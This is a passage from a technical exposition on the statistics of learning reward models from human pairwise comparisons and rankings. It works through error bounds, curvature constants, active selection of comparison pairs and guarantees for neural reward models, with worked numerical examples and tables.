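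### The cost of near-certain choices

The slope of the logistic function at t is 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)), which falls as t moves away from zero. So γ is the slope at D, the largest reward difference that the allowed weights can produce in a compared pair.

Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than L. Each reward then lies between −LR and LR, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LR. The statement of Lemma 3.1 evaluates the slope at LR, but its proof and the paper's Theorem 4.2 both use 2LR, so the statement appears to contain a slip. It would be right if L bounded the feature differences instead of the features. With LR = 3, the correction lowers γ from 0.045 to 0.0025, which raises the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee more than 300-fold.

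Because the number of comparisons required grows as 1/γ², the cost rises steeply with D:

| Largest reward difference, D | Chance of choosing the worse response | γ | Comparisons required, relative to D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 35 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 1,800 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.0003 | 98,000 |

The allowed weights can make D much larger than any true difference. Suppose compared responses differ by up to 2 points of accuracy and 500 words. Their true rewards differ by at most 2.5, where the slope is 0.070. The bound R = 1.1 is close to the true weights' norm of 1.005, but it still allows weights that fall almost entirely on length. These can produce a difference of 5.9, which lowers γ to 0.0027.

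Much of the factor of 1,800 comes from the method of proof, which combines the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible noise variance, 1/4. In any one comparison, however, the noise variance equals the curvature, so a lopsided comparison has little of either. If every true reward difference were 6, J would be 0.0025 Σ, and the squared data-weighted error in large samples would be about d/(0.0025n). Differences of 6 would then require 43 times as many comparisons as differences of 2 for the same accuracy. No estimator that uses a fixed set of near-certain comparisons can avoid this in large samples, because the choices carry so little information.

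A finite-sample bound can keep part of the saving. When its argument moves by h, the slope of the logistic function falls by a factor of at most e^h. Its average between the true and fitted reward differences is therefore at least 1/(1 + 2D) times its value at the truth. Repeating the proof with J in place of γΣ gives

average of ΔᵀJΔ ≤ (1 + 2D)² d/n.

The squared data-weighted error then grows with one factor of the inverse slope instead of two, with the slope taken at the largest true difference. In the example with D = 5.9, the bound on the squared error falls about 15-fold. But if the true differences are as large as D, the factor (1 + 2D)² cancels the gain until D reaches about 7.

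Later work has removed the exponential dependence for a different problem, in which an algorithm collects new comparisons while it trains the policy. Researchers usually measure success there by cumulative regret, the total true reward lost by not using the best policy from the start. Chen and colleagues present a bound for one such algorithm, VPO, that contains the factor exp(2r + r/β), where r limits the size of the weights and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 160,000.

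*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disproves an earlier conjecture that such a factor might be unavoidable. It introduces SE-POPO, the first algorithm whose sample requirement does not grow exponentially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Li and Yan that modifies VPO to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to measure improvement against the current policy instead of a fixed one. For a finite set of options, the method's regret over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. When β is well above zero, this regret grows faster than the usual √T, so learning is slower.

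Neither result improves the guarantee for θ̂ on an existing dataset. An algorithm can have low regret without precisely estimating how bad the worst responses are, whereas the parameter bound covers every direction in the data.

### Rankings of several responses

For rankings of K responses, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both fitting methods. Splitting each ranking into pairs gives the same bound as Lemma 3.1, with γ evaluated at 2LR, where n is the number of rankings and Σ averages over all the pairs within them. The bound for the full ranking likelihood multiplies d + log(1/η) by K⁴ and uses γ = e^(−4LR). The bound for splitting is tighter, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose analysis of the full likelihood. The printed proofs treat the squared length of the noise vector as if it did not grow with n. Applying the argument for pairs, which counts only the d directions that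 matter, fixes this step without changing the stated rates.

In large samples the order reverses, and the full likelihood has the smaller variance. Its covariance is J⁻¹/n, where J is now the information in one ranking, and no regular estimator has a smaller one. Splitting has a larger covariance because the pairs from one ranking share the same noise. (The formula for J in the paper's theorem lacks a factor of 1/2 that appears in the proof's Hessian, so for K = 2 it gives twice the true information.)

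When all the responses are equally good, both variances have exact formulas. Choosing a favourite from m responses carries as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) separate comparisons of random pairs. Since a ranking is a sequence of such choices, it is worth

2(K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

comparisons. That is 3.8 for a ranking of four, although splitting produces six pairs, and 12.3 for a ranking of nine, which produces 36. Splitting keeps 94% of the available information at K = 4 and 88% at K = 9. If developers treat the pairs as independent when they compute standard errors, the results are 23% too small at K = 4 and 45% too small at K = 9.

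Zhu and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern with unequal rewards. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and fitted the model to between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both methods converged. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap in error was wider with nine responses than with four.

Shah and colleagues proved that when annotators name only their favourite among m options, the squared data-weighted error still scales as d/n, and m changes only the constants. If the options are equally good, one such choice gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons when m = 4, and always less than two however large m is. Both papers restrict their analysis to small sets, citing psychological research that recommends offering people no more than seven options.

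### Whole trajectories and demonstrations

Annotators sometimes compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of actions, such as a robot's two attempts at a task. If each trajectory has H steps and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, the Bradley-Terry model applies to the total rewards. Each δᵢ becomes the difference between the two trajectories' summed features, and the same proof applies.

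The curvature constant γ is smaller for trajectories because their total rewards can differ by as much as 2HLR. Zhu and colleagues' lemma for trajectories gives γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2HLR)), which omits a term, e^(2HLR), that the appendix includes in the denominator. Without that term, γ would always exceed 1/4, the maximum slope of the logistic function. If each step can contribute a reward difference of 1, then γ is 0.20 for one step and 0.000045 for ten, and the bound requires about 19 million times as many comparisons for ten steps as for one. The total rewards of actual trajectories usually differ by much less than this worst case, since gains at some steps offset losses at others.

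Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations rather than comparisons. In the maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, an expert picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is Luce's rule with every possible trajectory as an option. Maximum likelihood therefore matches the model's expected features to the expert's average features, as it does for pairwise choices. Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected features from how often the model visits each state, which avoids listing all the trajectories.

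Zhu and colleagues derived the first finite-sample bound for this method. It applies to environments with deterministic transitions and has the form of Lemma 3.1, but with d + log(1/η) multiplied by N², where N is the largest number of trajectories available from any starting point. With ten steps and four actions per step, N is about a million and N² is about a trillion. The stated curvature constant, e^(−4LR)/2, also omits the number of steps, although the model depends on total rewards.

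The factor N² probably comes more from the proof than from the difficulty of the problem. If all trajectories have equal reward, a demonstration is a choice among N equally good options, and it gives almost as much information as two random comparisons, however large N is. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve the bound.

### When part of the situation is hidden

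All these results assume that the learner knows the features exactly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, the true state is hidden, as a user's goals are hidden from a chatbot. After each observation, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. The update relies on an estimated model of how states change and what observations they produce. Errors in this model distort the beliefs, so the learner computes the wrong features for each trajectory.

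Let b be a bound on the average belief error along a trajectory, measured in total variation distance. With the symbols used above, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the error is

√d/(γ√n) + HLb(1 + HLR)/(γ√λ) + R√λ.

The curvature constant is again the slope at 2HLR. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as annotators make more comparisons. The second comes from the wrong features. The third comes from adding λ to the comparison covariance, and here λ cannot be zero because it is proportional to H²L²b(1 + b) in the proof. For small b, the second and third terms are both proportional to √b. More comparisons do not directly reduce either term, and halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. Zolnouri and Cayci also give a shorter summary of the bound that omits the 1/γ in the second term, which is a factor of 400 if γ is 0.0025.

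The bound on b requires old errors in the beliefs to fade. Zolnouri and Cayci guarantee this by requiring different states to overlap enough in the next states and observations they lead to. The condition holds, but only narrowly, if every two states share at least 50% of their probability over next states and 70% over observations. Under their bound, the expected belief error can then reach 20 times the error that the estimated model introduces at each step.

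## Which comparisons teach the most?

The guarantee for the fitted weights counts error only in directions that annotators compared, so it holds even for a badly chosen set of pairs. A bound on the weights themselves also needs the smallest eigenvalue of the comparison covariance Σ, written λmin. Since ΔᵀΣΔ is at least λmin‖Δ‖²,

‖Δ‖ ≤ data-weighted error / √λmin.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that the ordinary error then also shrinks as √(d/n), provided λmin stays above a fixed positive number.

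In the running example with 10,000 comparisons, Σ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so λmin is 0.01. A data-weighted error of 0.028 therefore means the ordinary error could be as high as 0.28. The typical error is about 0.2, nearly all of it in the length weight, because the compared responses typically differed by only 10 words. Reducing that weight's standard error to 0.05 would take 160,000 such comparisons, but only 1,600 if the responses differed by 100 words. The longer gap barely reduces the curvature, since 100 words shift the reward by only 0.1.

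### Comparing ten items

When each item has its own reward, Σ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each edge weighted by the share of comparisons it receives. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero because of the free constant in the rewards, so the second smallest, λ₂, takes the place of λmin. Theorem 2 of Shah and colleagues bounds the expected squared error, summed over d items, by a constant times

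d / (λ₂n),

where the constant depends on the range of the rewards. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian always sum to 2, so λ₂ can't exceed 2/(d − 1). Comparing all pairs equally often reaches this limit.

For ten items, suppose annotators compare all 45 pairs, or compare one central item with each of the other nine (a star), or compare only neighbours in a line (a chain):

| Pairs compared | λ₂ | d/λ₂ | Sum of 1/eigenvalue | Typical error per item, n = 1,000 |
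|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.222 | 45 | 40.5 | 0.13 |
| Star | 0.111 | 90 | 72.9 | 0.17 |
| Chain | 0.011 | 920 | 148.5 | 0.24 |

The bound is 20 times larger for the chain than for comparing all pairs, mostly because it uses only the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. If the items are nearly equal in quality, the large-sample covariance from the previous section gives a total squared error of 4/n times the sum of the reciprocals of all the non-zero eigenvalues. This error is 3.7 times larger for the chain than for all pairs. Shah and colleagues conjecture that this sum governs the worst-case error for choices in general, and proved it for the case where annotators report reward differences as numbers.

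The chain does badly because errors accumulate along it. Each of its nine links receives n/9 comparisons, so the estimated difference between neighbours has variance 36/n. The estimated difference between the two ends is the sum of nine such estimates, so its variance is 324/n. Comparing all pairs gives variance 36/n for every difference, however far apart the items are. The gap widens with more items, and for 100 items the chain's total squared error is 34 times as large as that from comparing all pairs.

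A star design, which compares one central item with each of the others, uses far fewer distinct pairs than the full set. If choices are near-even, it needs less than twice as many comparisons in total for the same accuracy. If the central item beats all the others by 5 units of reward, each comparison carries so little information that the star needs about 38 times as many comparisons as it would with near-even choices. The central item should therefore be of middling quality.

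Shah and colleagues tested five arrangements with 140 workers per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Errors were generally lowest when workers compared all pairs and highest with the chain.

### Margin and connectivity

The value of λmin depends on the units of the features, and nothing in it reflects which responses the reward model will later have to score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure that avoids both problems. For two candidate reward functions f and g, let h = f − g. The connectivity of a dataset is the smallest value, over all such pairs of functions, of

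average of (h(A) − h(B))² over compared pairs / variance of h over test responses to the same prompt.

If connectivity is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on every compared pair and still disagree about the test responses. For separate items with a uniform test distribution, connectivity is d times λ₂. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ once the features are transformed to be uncorrelated with unit variance on the test responses. If each compared pair consists of two independent draws from the test distribution, connectivity is 2. If the compared responses typically differ in length by 10 words but the lengths of test responses have a standard deviation of 100 words, connectivity is at most 0.01.

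Connectivity limits the error in estimated reward differences. Whether an error reverses a ranking depends also on the margin, the size of the true reward difference between the two responses. An error smaller than the margin cannot change which response scores higher. For any threshold k, a pair is therefore in the right order if its margin is at least k and its error is below k. Markov's inequality bounds the share of larger errors, so

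accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with margin at least k − (mean squared error)/k².

Suppose 95% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.2 and the mean squared error is at most 0.002. Accuracy is then at least 95% − 5% = 90%. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound on the squared error, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 85%. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on that error covers any bounded class of reward functions, but for a class of fixed size it falls only as 1/√n, whereas the linear bound falls as 1/n.

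Their experiments used 16 synthetic items and a small neural network, with true scores between −1 and 1. They drew each rejected response from one distribution and each chosen response from another, and set the ratio of the two distributions so that the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. When they spaced the true scores evenly, which enlarges the smallest margins without changing the ranking, the fitted model ranked more pairs correctly. The improvement was largest when data was scarce and on pairs whose scores had been closest.

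They then varied how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity and accuracy both fell at the extremes, where the rejected responses were mostly bad (easy negatives) or mostly good (hard negatives). The term "easy negatives" is slightly misleading here because the ratio of the two distributions is fixed, so when nearly all rejected responses are bad, nearly all chosen ones are bad too. Either extreme therefore compares a few similar responses and misses the rest of the range.

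Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and sometimes poor even when it was high. In a further test, Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true scores by different factors and adjusted the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This always raised connectivity but improved accuracy only when the factor was large. With a small factor, the margins were too narrow for the network to learn the ranking, whichever pairs it was trained on. Ge and colleagues proved that, in the extreme case where every available pair is close enough to a tie, the number of comparisons needed to predict the better response can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

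A developer cannot simply apply this recipe, because setting the ratio of the two distributions requires knowing the true reward.

### Choosing pairs as the answers arrive

Developers can instead fit a provisional reward model, use it to choose the next pairs, and refit. The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs whose predicted choice is closest to 50:50, which have the smallest |θ̂·δ|. These pairs have the most curvature, but their δ vectors can all point in similar directions. If every selected pair had θ̂·δ = 0, then Σθ̂ would be zero and the data could not be used to estimate the overall scale of the weights.

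D-optimal design picks pairs to maximise the determinant of the accumulated information matrix M, which shrinks the volume of the confidence region for θ. Adding a pair with feature difference δ multiplies the determinant by

1 + w δᵀM⁻¹δ,

where w is the slope of the logistic function at θ̂·δ. A pair is valuable if annotators would be divided over it and the current data say little about its direction. After the 10,000 comparisons in the running example, M has about 2,500 and 25 on its diagonal. For two responses of equal length that differ by one point of accuracy, the added term is 0.00008. For two equally accurate responses that differ by 500 words it is 0.235, about 3,000 times larger.

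*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two language models' answers. Most of the new labels came from 17 language models acting as judges, and each run used 256 to 1,024 judge labels and 32 to 512 human labels. Regret here is the KL-penalised reward lost by optimising the fitted reward instead of a reference reward that Du and colleagues had fitted to separate human choices.

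| Selection method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection, while uncertainty sampling did worse than adding no labels. Accuracy barely changed. This may be because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a KL-penalised policy also depends on their scale, which is hard to estimate from the near-ties that uncertainty sampling picks. The fitted rewards had only two features, so the result may not hold for larger models.

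The last row of the table is Du and colleagues' own method. They model a judge's log-odds as the human reward difference plus a bias term. If a judge favours long answers, its labels on pairs of unequal length cannot separate the human weight on length from the judge's bias. Plain D-optimal design still treats these labels as informative about human preferences. Du and colleagues subtract the information that the bias could explain, and give more weight to errors that would change the policy. This cut regret by a further 19% and beat D-optimal selection in 12 of 15 random splits of the data. In simulations, the adjustment made results worse when they had to learn the form of the bias from too few earlier examples.

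Selection can also be wasteful when it targets uncertainty that no longer matters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a developer who only needs the right order for every pair. If the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2, the order is settled, although the interval is wide. If it is 0.2 ± 0.5, the order is still open. G-optimal design, which aims to reduce the largest uncertainty, would spend the next label on the wide interval. Zhao and Jun instead pick the pair with the largest value of

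interval half-width − |θ̂·δ|,

which is −1 for the settled pair and 0.3 for the open one.

Zhao and Jun compare how many labels two rules need for d unrelated pairs, all with a true reward difference of 1 except one with a small difference ε. Picking the pair with the widest interval spreads the labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, about d/ε² in total. Their own rule stops querying a pair once its order is clear and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report that their method gave better held-out accuracy and best-of-N selection than five others on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

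Adaptive selection complicates the statistics. Zhao and Jun use confidence intervals that assume earlier answers did not influence which pairs came later, so their algorithm with a full guarantee ends by collecting new labels for all the pairs it selected. For large networks, the information matrix also relies on treating the reward as locally linear, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good this approximation is.

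### What random pairs cannot reveal

Ge and colleagues distinguish predicting choices from recovering the weights, which they assume are non-negative and sum to one. If annotators always choose the better response, a learner that receives random pairs can predict all but a fraction ε of future choices after about d/ε comparisons, but it may never recover the weights. For example, if one response in every pair is better on every feature, annotators choose it whatever the weights are, so the learner learns nothing about the trade-offs from any number of comparisons.

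With Bradley-Terry noise, the choice frequencies also reveal the sizes of the reward differences, which determine the weights if the pairs are varied enough.

A learner that can construct its own pairs does not need the noise. It can ask about two responses that would tie if the weights lay in the middle of their remaining range, and the answer rules out about half of that range. Ge and colleagues proved that this method takes on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions to estimate the weights to within ε. For two features and ε = 0.01, seven questions are enough.

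When answers are noisy, they repeat each question and take the majority answer. As the range narrows, the two responses come closer to a tie, and the number of repeats needed grows as 1/ε². In the same example, their guarantee is very loose and requires about three million repeats per question. Maximum likelihood would reach a typical error of 0.01 with about 20,000 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit in opposite directions on the two features, which is still thousands of times more than the seven needed without noise. Choosing pairs well reduces the constant factor in the error and avoids leaving parts of the reward unmeasured, but with noisy answers the error still shrinks only as 1/√n.

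Both results assume that the learner can produce responses with any features, but developers of language models usually have to choose from a pool of responses that a model has already written.

### Choices against ratings

Developers could also ask for a numerical rating of each response. Since the error scales in the same way for both methods, the better one depends on how noisy people are at each task. Shah and colleagues gave 100 Mechanical Turk workers either the rating or the comparison version of seven tasks, then converted the ratings into choices. For five tasks they knew the right answers:

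| Task | Errors in direct choices | Errors in choices derived from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |

On the other two tasks, workers who made direct choices disagreed with each other less than workers who gave ratings about the relevance of search results (31% against 35%), but slightly more about advertising taglines (44% against 42%). Choices were faster on every task, taking 44% to 73% of the time that ratings took.

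A small difference in noise is enough to favour choices. Take ten items of nearly equal quality, and suppose a rating is the reward plus the same Gumbel error that annotators experience when they compare. After removing the average error, which affects all items equally, the total squared error is 148/n for n ratings and 162/n for n choices spread over all pairs. Ratings are therefore slightly better, but they lose this advantage if their noise has a standard deviation just 5% larger. (Shah and colleagues print d/n for the total error of both methods, which is the error per item. The total grows as d²/n.)

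In models fitted to the answers of five workers at a time, pairwise choices reduced the mean squared error from 0.330 to 0.168 for city distances and from 0.508 to 0.444 for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were practically equal.

### Choices without noise

Suppose the accuracy weight is known to be 1, the length weight b (per 100 words) is unknown, and annotators never make mistakes. Response A is 0.3 points more accurate than B and 200 words longer. If the annotator picks A, then 0.3 + 2b > 0, so b is above −0.15. In another pair, A is 0.1 points more accurate and 200 words longer. If the annotator picks B, then b is below −0.05. Each pair has a threshold like this, and the annotator's choice shows which side of it b is on.

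With n random pairs, the thresholds nearest to the true weight are about 1/n away, so the range of possible weights shrinks at that rate. If the thresholds are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, 10,000 choices leave a range of about 0.0002. With logistic noise, however, a choice near the threshold is almost a coin flip and rules nothing out, so the learner has to average many choices and the error falls only as 1/√n.

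Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, prove a 1/n rate, up to logarithms, for a related problem. They estimate the parameter of a probability distribution from random samples, each labelled good or bad in a way that depends on the same parameter. The rate holds when the labels change abruptly at a boundary, every change in the parameter moves that boundary, and moving the parameter by t changes a share of labels proportional to t. If the share grows only as t², the rate slows to 1/√n. They also prove that no estimator can improve on 1/n in general.

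The fast rate requires an estimator that treats every label as a hard constraint. Jourdan and Flammarion show that fitting a smooth logistic model to noiseless labels generally gives the slower rate and can converge to the wrong parameter. In the linear reward model, no finite parameter maximises the logistic likelihood of noiseless choices.

Their examples also show that neither labels nor comparisons are always more informative. Suppose a sample counts as better if it is more probable under an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. The density falls as the value rises, whatever the rate, so the smaller of two values is always better, and comparisons give no information about the rate. But a label for whether the density exceeds a fixed cutoff depends on the rate. In another example, comparisons are more informative than labels.

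Human choices are noisy. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, workers picked the wrong item in 6% to 40% of direct comparisons on the tasks with known answers. With that many errors in a large dataset, usually no weights would satisfy every choice, so an estimator built on hard constraints would find no solution.

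## Do the guarantees hold for neural reward models?

The linear guarantee covers a scalar head trained on a frozen language model, but most developers train the whole network. If the network can represent the true reward, the error in reward differences still shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the known bounds are too loose to give useful numbers for a large model. Like the linear bound, they also limit only the average error on the kind of pairs that annotators compared, and a policy's responses become less like those as it trains.

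### What changes when the features are learned

A tiny network might score a response as u · w · accuracy, where u and w are both trainable. If the true weight on accuracy is 1, (u, w) = (1, 1) is correct, and so are (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). Halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lies (0, 0), which gives every response the same score and every choice a probability of one half. The loss is higher there than at either end, so it is not convex. Its gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent started there would never move.

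The second derivatives show where convexity fails. Let t be the fitted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Hessian of the loss for one comparison is

σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) ∇t∇tᵀ − (1 − σ(t)) ∇²t.

The first term is the same as in the linear model, except that the gradient ∇t replaces the feature difference. The other term is zero for a linear reward but can have either sign in a network.

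Parameter error also stops being a sensible target. The parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2.8 apart and score every response identically. In a larger network, reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the parameters but not the rewards. A better target is the error in the reward difference for each compared pair,

eᵢ = [r̂(Aᵢ) − r̂(Bᵢ)] − [r₀(Aᵢ) − r₀(Bᵢ)],

where r̂ is the fitted reward and r₀ the true one. In the linear model, the average of eᵢ² is the squared data-weighted error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives similar practical advice, which is to judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, not by its raw score.

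### A bound that counts reward functions

Suppose the model can represent N different reward functions, one of which is the true reward, and r̂ is the one that makes the observed choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − η,

e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ² ≤ (2/γ²) log(N/η),

where γ is again the curvature constant, the smallest logistic slope. The right side does not grow with n, so the average squared error falls as 1/n.

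The proof compares likelihoods. Fix a candidate r, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that r and r₀ give to the first response in pair i. Let Λ be the likelihood of the choices under r divided by their likelihood under r₀. The choices are independent, so the average of √Λ over choices drawn from the true model is the product over pairs of

√(pᵢqᵢ) + √((1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)) = 1 − hᵢ²/2,

where hᵢ² = (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² + (√(1 − pᵢ) − √(1 − qᵢ))². Statisticians call hᵢ the Hellinger distance. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the product is at most e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of the hᵢ². By Markov's inequality, √Λ exceeds (N/η)e^(−S/2) with probability at most η/N. Adding these probabilities over all N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, every candidate satisfies

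½ log Λ ≤ log(N/η) − S/2.

The best-fitting candidate fits at least as well as r₀, which is also a candidate, so Λ ≥ 1 and S is at most 2 log(N/η). The result then follows because (pᵢ − qᵢ)² ≤ hᵢ² and an error of eᵢ in a reward difference changes the choice probability by at least γ|eᵢ|.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this form to prove a result about policies. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps the slope above 1/(2e), or about 0.184. Lemma 5 gives the constant as 2e, about 5.4, but it bounds squared differences, so the inverse slope must be squared, which gives 4e². Lemma 3 also omits a factor of 2 because it averages Λ instead of √Λ. The average of Λ is always 1, so it provides no information. With both corrections, the constant is 8e², about 59, or 11 times the printed value. The dependence on n and N stays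 the same.

A finer argument removes one factor of the inverse slope from the constant. The point (√p, √(1 − p)) lies on a quarter circle, and hᵢ is the straight-line distance between two such points. As the reward difference changes, the point moves along the circle at a rate of half the square root of the logistic slope. The straight line between two points on a quarter circle is at least 2√2/π times as long as the arc between them, so hᵢ² ≥ 2γeᵢ²/π² and the constant 2/γ² becomes π²/γ. For reward differences of up to 6, this lowers the constant from about 330,000 to 4,000.

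A network with continuous parameters represents infinitely many functions, so proofs usually choose a finite set that has a member close to every function in the class, and count its members instead. For d bounded parameters, the logarithm of the set's size is roughly d times a logarithmic factor. In the linear model this gives an error of order (d log n)/n, which is only a factor of log n larger than the d/n from the direct proof.

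Counting functions gives no useful bound for a large network. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent at most 2 to the power 9.6 billion functions, so log N could be as large as 6.7 billion. With 300,000 comparisons and Wu and colleagues' range of rewards, the corrected bound on the mean squared error is about 1.3 million, although the error cannot exceed 4. Fine-tuning probably reaches only a small fraction of these functions, since it starts from a pre-trained network, but the bound does not include a way to count them.

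### Bounds on the parameters

Another approach treats the network as nearly linear in its parameters. Close to some θ′,

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ′(x, y) + ∇r_θ′(x, y)·(θ − θ′),

so the gradient plays the role of the features. If the second derivatives have norm at most κ, this local linearisation is wrong by at most κ‖θ − θ′‖²/2. In the tiny network, take a response with accuracy 1 and start from (1, 1). The approximation predicts a reward of 1.2 at (1.1, 1.1), where the true value is 1.21, but predicts 3 instead of 4 at (2, 2).

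In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues use these ideas to extend their linear guarantee. They build Σ from the gradients of the reward differences at the true parameters, and let L bound the length of the reward's gradient. Their Theorem A.2 then gives

√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/η))/(γ²n) + (λ + κ/γ + LκR)R² ).

For a linear reward, κ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise, the terms containing κ remain no matter how many comparisons there are. With L = R = 1 and γ = 0.105, the data-weighted error can never exceed 4. If κ is 0.1, the bound levels off at about 1.0 times the constant C, and κ would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to level off at 0.1 times C.

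Zhu and colleagues left open how to make the error vanish. They showed that the true parameters minimise the expected loss even when the reward is nonlinear, but other parameters may minimise it too. In the tiny network, an estimate of (−1, −1) gives exactly the same rewards as the true parameters (1, 1), so no amount of data can rule it out, even though its data-weighted error is four times the typical accuracy difference in the compared pairs. Any bound on parameter error that vanishes must therefore rely on an assumption that excludes such duplicates.

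Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove an error bound that shrinks to zero as the data grow, under extra conditions. The term that is hard to bound is an average of the second derivatives of the reward differences, each multiplied by the noise in that choice. Zhu and colleagues bound it as if the noise never cancelled out. At the true parameters, however, the noise has mean zero, so the average shrinks as 1/√n. Chen, Chen and colleagues also limit how fast the second derivatives vary, which bounds how much the average changes between the true and fitted parameters. Their proof ends in a quadratic inequality that permits either a very small error or a very large one, and a cap on R excludes the large one.

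The conditions are very hard for a large network to meet. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ must be positive, which is impossible with more parameters than comparisons. Extra data may not help. In the tiny network, raising u slightly and lowering w by the same amount leaves the product almost unchanged, so Σ is always zero along (1, −1). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same redundancy, because their attention layers multiply weight matrices together, and one matrix can grow while another shrinks without changing the product. Guoxi Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound gives no guarantee when the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

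The largest permitted R also shrinks as the network grows. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 4L², so the smallest is at most 4L²/d. By the theorem's condition, the permitted R therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/d² if the limits on the derivatives stay fixed. For a network with 1,000 times as many parameters, the true parameters would have to lie in a ball whose radius is at least a million times smaller. Centring the ball on the pre-trained weights instead of on zero would make a small radius more plausible, but not one that small.

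The theory is more useful as a guide to collecting data for small models. Guoxi Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter reward network for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using 100 comparisons labelled by the environment's own reward. It ranked 73.4% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised accuracy to 77.4%. When they instead chose the 50 to increase the smallest eigenvalue of Σ at the fitted parameters, accuracy rose to 96.4%.

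### Rates for deep networks

Instead of counting functions or tracking parameters, a theorist can assume only that the reward is smooth. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, take a reward that depends on k input variables and has about q bounded derivatives. For Bradley-Terry choices, among others, they prove that the mean squared error of a suitably sized network is at most of order

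n^(−q/(k + 2q)),

leaving out logarithms. With ten inputs and q = 2 the exponent is 1/7, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons, compared with twice as many in the linear model. With 768 inputs, as many as the smallest GPT-2 has final activations, it takes about 10^116 times as many. Textbook rates for estimating smooth functions have twice this exponent, so some of the slowness comes from the proof. Even so, a reward that can vary freely in hundreds of directions is extremely hard to learn. Networks presumably succeed because real rewards have more structure than smoothness alone.

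The theorem also assumes a fixed list of actions, with every part of the list well connected by comparisons. This fits a robot with a few controls better than a chatbot that can write anything. The network the theorem prescribes is also very different from a language model, since the formula gives more than a million layers for q = 2, 768 inputs and 300,000 comparisons.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of network size in simulations with ten inputs, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 units and the depth from 3 to 13 layers. As the networks grew, the true reward lost by acting on the fitted model fell and then rose, but a wide range of sizes came close to the minimum. In another test, they made between 10% and 80% of the choices nearly random, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The lost reward became larger and more variable as this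 share increased.

### Measured curves

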